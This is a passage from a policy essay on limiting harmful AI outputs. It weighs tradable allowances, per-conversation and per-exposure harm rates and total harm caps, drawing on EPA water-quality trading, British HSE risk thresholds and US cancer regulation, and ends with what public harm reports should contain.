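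A size threshold would spare small companies the cost of compliance. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes covering only companies that use more than a certain amount of computation, and Anthropic wants regulators to avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. But a threshold of 50 million conversations would exempt B, which produces as much harm as A with a hundredth of the traffic. Exempting services with fewer than 50 harmful outputs a month would target the right companies, but to show that a service of B's size qualified, a company would have to read about 600,000 random conversations without finding a harmful one. At a minute each, that would take one person five years of work. A simpler rule could exempt small services by type, for example spreadsheet assistants but not companion apps.

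The regulator would also need to set aside a share of the total limit for exempt services, because together they could exceed the limit on their own. A hundred exempt services with 40 harmful outputs each would produce 4,000, twice the limit.

### Buying and selling allowances

Companies could also trade their shares. Suppose A has already fixed its easy problems, so preventing another harmful output would cost it $100, while B could prevent one for $10. With 600 allowances each and no trading, each company has to prevent 400 harmful outputs, at a combined cost of $44,000. With trading, B can prevent all 800 for $8,000 and sell 400 allowances to A, and the two companies still produce 1,200 harmful outputs in total.

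An auction should lead to the same division, because A would outbid B for the 1,000 allowances it needs, but the government would receive the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes another group's scenario, "Plan A", in which countries sell tradable permits to build robots and computing capacity and share the revenue among citizens. Those permits cap the inputs to AI rather than the harm it causes.

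In the example, A pays to avoid making any improvement. This matters little for phosphorus, because a pound from one factory does much the same damage as a pound from another nearby. Even so, EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Water Quality Trading* restricts trades to a single watershed. EPA's *Water Quality Trading Policy* supports trades in nutrients and sediment but not in toxic substances that persist and build up in living things. It also rejects any trade that would cause a toxic effect or exceed a limit set to protect human health. If a factory bought the right to discharge more poison, a cut on another river would not help the people downstream of the factory.

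Many harmful outputs resemble the poison more than the phosphorus. If a chatbot undresses a woman in a photo, it doesn't help her that another company has sent fewer scam messages. A defender of trading could reply that any limit above zero accepts some victims, and that trading reduces their number if the regulator uses the savings to tighten the limit. With trading, the $44,000 that the companies would have spent to prevent 800 harmful outputs could prevent 1,340. If each output has one victim, this would spare 540 more people, who are as real as the victims A leaves unprotected even though nobody knows in advance who they would be.

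That argument is serious, and probably good enough for small financial losses, since companies can repay the victims. It is much less persuasive for sexual images of children or encouragement of suicide. In those cases, a company would be paying to leave in place a fault it knows about and can afford to fix, and no later payment makes up for the harm. A regulator could follow the EPA and allow trading only for some types of harm, and only within each type. It could also specify that an allowance never protects a company from a victim's lawsuit.

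The savings may not appear. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation (2019) wrote that water quality markets had struggled to catch on after decades of promotion, even though most of the pollutants traded raise few moral objections. An AI market might have only a few large buyers and sellers, and one of them could buy up allowances to keep smaller rivals from growing.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't count the conversations. In the regulator's formula, the 500 harmful outputs set aside for such models correspond to farm runoff, an estimate that no permit holder has to meet. If the true figure is 1,500, society exceeds its total even if A and B fully comply. Strict limits on A and B could raise the figure further, because people whose harmful requests they refuse can download a model instead.

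The federal definition of a TMDL, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets regulators relax the limits on point sources if better controls on nonpoint sources allow it. Applied in reverse, the same rule would shrink the shares of A and B whenever open-weight models caused more harm. That would keep total harm within the limit, but it would penalize two companies for harm they didn't cause and can't prevent.

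A regulator could measure some use of open-weight models, because some companies run them for paying customers. It could give these companies shares of the total and sample their logs, as it would for any other service. Private use can be controlled only before the developer releases the model, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. A regulator could require an estimate of the expected harm before release and deduct it from the developer's share for as long as people use the model, but it would have few ways to check the estimate later.

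Surveys of victims offer a rough check on the totals from company logs. If the surveys indicated 3,000 AI-assisted frauds a month and the logs of metered services accounted for 1,200, the other 1,800 would come from open-weight models, foreign services and cases that auditors had missed. A rise in that remainder would be a warning, but it wouldn't show which model was responsible. The method also fails when victims can't tell that a criminal used AI.

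### Models inside other companies' products

Many companies build products on a model they rent from its developer. A harmful reply in a companion app may then appear in the logs of the app, the developer, and perhaps a cloud company between them. Suppose a developer's own chatbot produces 700 harmful outputs a month and apps built on its model produce another 300. If the developer reports all 1,000 and the apps also report their 300, the regulator counts 1,300. The regulator counts only 700 if the developer reports just its own chatbot's outputs and the apps fall below the size threshold for reporting.

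A regulator could avoid both errors by counting each output where it reaches a person or takes effect. An app's filter might block a reply that the developer's log records as harmful, and that reply should not count towards society's total. Auditors would need a shared identifier for each reply to match the developer's log with the app's.

More than one company can be responsible for an output that is counted only once. A factory that discharges into a public sewer has its own limits, and the sewage works has a permit as well, but the river receives the pollution only once. Similarly, a regulator could limit both the app company, which chooses the audience and instructs the model, and the developer, which trains the model. If only app companies had limits, a developer could supply a thousand of them, each small enough to be exempt, and no company would be responsible for the total.

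## When a rate is the better measure, and limits that use both

Someone choosing between two AI services, or a regulator deciding which to inspect first, needs the harm rate, because a harm total doesn't show which company is more careful. In the earlier example, services A and B each produced 1,000 harmful outputs a month, but A had a billion conversations and B had 10 million, so B's harm rate was 100 times higher.

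### What a rate shows

Rates are also better for judging safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues point out that someone who saw only their rising total for chatbots and self-harm might conclude that chatbots were becoming riskier, when each use was becoming safer. A company that halves its harm rate while its traffic triples has done something useful, but the total alone wouldn't show it.

A rate may be enough for choosing between models. When Yu and colleagues adjust failure rates for how common each harm is in real traffic, the models' ranking doesn't change, because the adjustment is the same for every model.

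The best argument for rates is that they track the risk to one user. If a share p of conversations is harmful and a person has n conversations a year, then:

chance of at least one harmful output = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a rate of 1 harmful output per million conversations, a user who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 0.1% chance of receiving a harmful output that year. That chance is the same whether the service has 1,000 users or a billion. If the service grows tenfold, a fixed limit on total harmful outputs forces the company to cut each user's chance to about 0.01%. An existing user gains little from that, and may lose more than they gain if the company does so by refusing harmless requests.

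However, the calculation gives every user the average risk. Suppose all the harmful outputs occur in the 1% of conversations that mention suicide, where the rate is 1 in 10,000. A person who has 1,000 of those conversations in a year has an almost 10% chance of receiving a harmful output, while someone who only asks about spreadsheets has none. Measuring individual risk therefore requires a rate per exposure, which here means per conversation that mentions suicide.

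### Benefits, and the harm that AI replaces

A fixed limit on total harm ignores benefits, which also grow with use. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, wrote in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that electricity kills people every year, at an individual risk of around one in a million, but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. A fixed limit on electrocutions might have slowed the spread of electricity and led to more deaths.

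AI may also replace something worse. Suppose a million people a year take a medical question to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice 1% of the time. They would otherwise have asked an online forum that does so 3% of the time. The chatbot gives dangerous advice to 10,000 people, but the forum would have given it to 30,000. If a regulator limits the chatbot to 5,000 cases a year and the company turns away half its users to comply, 5,000 people get dangerous advice from the chatbot and 15,000 get it from the forum, which is twice as many in total as without the limit.

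Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators have compared nuclear power with coal, "the competing form of generating electricity". Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis of AI must likewise subtract the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes of harm.

This is a good reason to consider the alternative before limiting gross harm, but it doesn't show that a rate is the right measure, because net harm is itself a total. In the example, comparing the two rates is enough to show that the chatbot is better than the forum, but we also need the number of users to calculate that it spares 20,000 people. If the forum's rate were 0.5%, the chatbot would harm an extra 5,000 people, and more with every user who switched.

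The baseline is also easy to abuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the most advanced AI companies widely and inconsistently use marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues worry about counting competitors' expected systems in the baseline, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. Some harms also don't replace harm that would have happened anyway. For example, a person who uses a chatbot to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo would often not have had the skill to do it by hand.

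### Weighing misuse against use

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell offer a way to weigh the benefits of use against the harm from misuse. They multiply two ratios:

value ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a misuse ÷ effect on a use)

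A restriction does more good than harm when the product is above 1, because the harm it prevents then exceeds the value it destroys.

Suppose a service has 10 million legitimate uses a year, worth $1 each, and 1,000 misuses that each do $500 of damage. The value ratio is 0.05, so the service does 20 times as much good as harm. A filter that blocks 80% of the misuses and 0.1% of the legitimate uses prevents $400,000 of harm and costs users $10,000. Its targetedness ratio is 800, and the product of the two ratios is 40. Removing a whole feature might stop the same 80% of misuses but also 20% of legitimate uses. Users would then lose $2 million, and the product would be 0.2.

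The value ratio contains a harm rate, misuses per use. Adding harmless uses dilutes that rate, but it weakens the case only for a restriction that would affect the added users. If 10 million homework conversations join the service, the harm rate halves to 0.025. If the filter never blocks homework, the share of legitimate uses that it wrongly blocks also halves, so the product is still 40. If removing the feature also took away 20% of the homework help, the product for removal would fall to 0.1.

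The ratios leave out the cost of building the filter, and whether that cost is justified depends on the total. A $300,000 filter would be worth building for this service, where it saves a net $390,000 in the first year. On a service with the same rates and a tenth of the use, it would save only $39,000, far less than it cost to build. Anderljung and Hazell similarly argue that harm that is large "in absolute terms" justifies spending more on a well-targeted restriction, even when a system's benefits outweigh its misuse.

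They also note that preventing misuse can increase use. They cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam without anti-spam technology, in which case many would presumably give up on email.

### When the victim is a third party

The argument from individual risk works for people who are harmed by their own conversations. In most misuse the victim is somebody else, and harm per conversation then measures nobody's risk. If every potential target is equally likely to be attacked, a person's yearly risk is:

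risk to a potential victim = attacks × chance that each succeeds ÷ number of potential targets

Suppose criminals use a chatbot to attempt 100,000 frauds a year in a country of 50 million people, and 2% succeed. That makes 2,000 victims, or 1 person in 25,000. If the chatbot handles a billion conversations a year, the rate is one attempted fraud per 10,000 conversations.

| Change | Attempted frauds per conversation | Risk to a member of the public |
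|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Harmless use doubles the traffic | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Use and fraud both double | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 |

The harm rate halves when nobody is safer, and stays the same when everybody's risk has doubled.

Risk per member of the public is also a rate, but an AI company can't easily dilute it. A country's population might grow by 1% in a year when a chatbot's traffic doubles, so a limit on this risk works almost like a limit on the total. But the numbers are hard to get. Mengesha and colleagues could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator. They consider this weak and say the denominator that matters is the number of people criminals actually target, which is harder to estimate. They could not classify the trends in deepfake scams or cyberattacks, partly because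 nobody reports the failed attempts.

Many potential fraud victims use AI too and share in its benefits, as pedestrians benefit from delivery lorries. A defender of rates could point this out, and it is a reason to tolerate some risk. But we would then need to weigh each person's risk against that person's own benefits, so the number of conversations other people have would still be the wrong denominator.

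### Individual and societal risk in British industry

Industrial safety has long dealt with both concerns. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to the engineer Chauncey Starr. In current use, individual risk is one person's probability of dying in a given year, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people.

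HSE's 2001 framework has guidelines for both:

| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| One accident at a major site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers because others impose the risk on the public "in the wider interest of society". A fraud victim is in much the same position. Between the upper and lower limits, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and benefits and costs count. Above the upper limit, benefits normally don't count.

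Each kind of limit catches cases that the other misses. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill 50 of the 5,000 people living nearby, with the wind determining which 50. Each resident's risk is 1 in 200,000, well within the individual limit, but the accident is two and a half times as likely as the societal limit allows. Suppose instead that a leak threatens only one cottage, where each of the four residents has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying each year. The leak could not kill 50 people, so the societal limit does not apply, but each resident's risk is twice the individual limit.

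HSE took its 50-death figure from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. To extend it to accidents of other sizes, engineers use a curve of frequency against number of deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors and since withdrawn, assumes a line on which an accident that is ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare:

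highest tolerable yearly frequency of N or more deaths = 0.01 ÷ N

This gives 1 in 1,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 5,000 for 50 and 1 in 50,000 for 500. At a site exactly on the line, accidents of up to 1,000 deaths would kill an average of 0.075 people a year, or one every 13 years. Other authorities draw the line elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

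The societal limit applies to one event at one site, so it isn't quite a limit on total harm. If 100 sites were each just within it, the country would have about a 1 in 50 chance each year of an accident with 50 or more deaths. The limit also doesn't count deaths that occur one at a time. It is therefore a better model for limits on AI-assisted attacks with many victims than for limits on thousands of separate frauds.

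HSE accepts in its framework that each person's average risk can be low while "the totality of such risks across the affected population" is unacceptable. In the late 1990s, for example, the risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable. HSE still responded to these scattered deaths with enforcement action and publicity campaigns, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

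Britain's experience supports having a societal limit more than it supports enforcing one. HSE's individual limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. The withdrawn guidance says that inspectors did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk, and asked companies to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. But the framework itself remains in place, and HSE said in 2025 that it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

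Regulators in other fields also consider both rates and totals. The US nuclear regulator considers individual risk within one mile of a plant and societal risk within 50 miles. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Food and Drug Administration assesses medical devices in clinical trials using the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that it harms a patient, and the total number of patients exposed.

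### How population size affected American cancer rules

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, collected 132 US federal decisions on substances that may cause cancer. They recorded the estimates officials had of the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the expected number of cancers.

Travis and colleagues found no strong correlation between population size and the likelihood of regulation in 58 cases with figures for both individual risk and population. The number of people exposed ranged from 9,700 to 230 million, the country's whole population at the time. Agencies regulated every substance that gave the most exposed members of the public a lifetime cancer risk above 4 in 1,000, whatever the size of the exposed population.

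Population size mattered more when the researchers added 19 workplace decisions and compared individual risk with the expected number of cancers. Agencies never acted on individual risks below 1 in 10,000 for small populations, or below 1 in a million for the whole country. The level above which they always acted was also lower for the whole country, at about 3 in 10,000, compared with about 4 in 1,000 for small populations.

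The Environmental Protection Agency once declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants because it expected them to cause less than one cancer death a year. It admitted that the "relatively high risk" to the most exposed people "might well have led to a decision to regulate".

These levels fall between a rate-based and a total-based limit. If everyone in a town of 10,000 had a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk, there would be one extra cancer. If 230 million people each had a one in a million risk, there would be 230. The population is 23,000 times as large, but the tolerated number of cancers is only 230 times as large. Under a pure rate limit, that number would also have been 23,000 times as large, while under a fixed total it would have stayed at one.

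Between the two levels, agencies regulated when saving a life cost less than $2 million and otherwise did not, though this finding comes from limited data. The pattern may also be specific to the 1980s, when nearly all the decisions behind it were made. Before 1980, agencies generally treated a risk of one in a million as negligible for any population. The study describes what officials did, so it can't show that they were right to leave a small town with a risk they would not have accepted for the country.

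### A limit with two parts

An AI regulator could set both a maximum harm rate that every service must meet and a harm total that triggers action. This would be a new kind of rule for the most advanced AI, where companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

Suppose the regulator sets limits for conversations that mention suicide or self-harm. It allows harmful responses in at most 1% of them and reviews any service with more than 1,000 harmful responses a day. The table applies these limits to a small companion app, the same app after an office-software company buys it, and a large chatbot.

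| | Companion app | App merged with office software | Large chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100,000 | 2 million | 100 million |
| Conversations that mention suicide or self-harm | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Harmful responses a day | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harm per conversation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Harm per exposure | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Maximum rate (1% of exposures) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
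| Total that triggers a review (1,000 a day) | Below | Below | Above |

The app is too small to exceed the limit on total harm, but it exceeds the maximum rate because it gives vulnerable users harmful responses 25 times as often as the chatbot does. The chatbot is far safer per exposure but exceeds the total because it produces 20 times as many harmful responses. The rate has to be measured per exposure. If the regulator had set the maximum at 1 in 10,000 conversations, the merged app would have passed both parts of the limit because its other conversations would have diluted the rate. For harm to third parties, the regulator could use the risk to potential victims.

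The two parts should have different consequences. A service that exceeds the rate limit is unsafe for the people who rely on it, and the regulator could require a fix before the company serves any more of them. A service that exceeds the total limit may just be good and popular. Shutting it down could send its users to the app, so the regulator could require every further safeguard that is reasonably practicable.

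British practice helps specify that requirement. Companies have to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The withdrawn HSE guidance assumes that the most a company must spend starts at the value of the benefit and rises with the risk, and it mentions a suggested maximum of 10 times the benefit. If a safeguard would prevent harm worth $10 million a year, a company just above the trigger might have to spend up to $10 million a year on it, while a company far above the trigger might have to spend up to $100 million a year.

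Checking both parts takes fairly little work, because auditors can sample from the exposed conversations. By the rule of three, finding no harmful responses in 300 of these conversations would show that a service's rate is below 1%. One person could read that many in five hours, at a minute each. A sample of the same size from the companion app would contain about 15 harmful responses. A sample of 10,000 conversations from the large chatbot would contain about 20, which would put its daily total between roughly 1,200 and 3,100, above the trigger.

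This design still has gaps. If 500 small apps each had 2,000 exposures a day and just met the 1% limit, together they would produce 10,000 harmful responses a day, but none would reach the trigger. Only a limit on the whole industry's total would address this. Neither part of the design would help against a single weapon recipe. The regulator would also have to choose both numbers with no equivalent of Canvey Island to guide it.

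### What a report should contain

A public report needs enough detail for readers to calculate both the rate and the total. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template that forces a company to define both: among a given group with a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? The large chatbot's report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numerator | 2,000 harmful responses a day |
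| Denominators | 1 million conversations that mention suicide or self-harm, out of 100 million |
| Definition | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it (unchanged since the last report) |
| Detection method | Clinicians read 10,000 of the 1 million conversations, which an auditor drew at random |
| Uncertainty | 95% range of 1,200 to 3,100 a day |
| Severity | 1,900 failures to discourage self-harm and 100 cases of encouragement |

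Each severity figure needs its own margin of error. An estimate of 100 cases of encouragement a day comes from a single case in the sample, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 560. If encouragement is the grade that matters most, the company needs a larger sample. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate, and saying so, when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100 and experts can't narrow it.

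The detection method can matter more than sampling error. Anterola and colleagues report that the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. They use an estimate of $500 billion for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, about 30 times as much. The estimate is higher partly because it covers the whole world and defines cost more broadly, but also because many victims never complain. A company that counted only user complaints would also miss harm that users didn't report.

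Under Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies would also describe their safeguards and how they enforce their rules, and analyze how well each works. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, would add trends in use and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). They would separate safety incidents from security incidents and send some information only to the government because publishing it could be harmful.

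A report should give changes in absolute numbers as well as percentages. Koessler and colleagues note that a percentage rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more extra deaths than the same percentage rise in deaths from sharks.

People can respond differently to mathematically equivalent figures. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), the psychologists Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% of clinicians refused. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, 41% refused. In *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although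 the second rate is almost twice as high.

Both experiments gave people a denominator, so they don't show how the public would react to a total alone. But they suggest that whoever chooses the format can influence people's judgement. The large chatbot's maker could advertise 1 harmful response in 50,000 conversations, while its critics could publicise 730,000 harmful responses a year. A regulator could require companies to publish the rate and the total together, for the same period and with the same denominators in every report.
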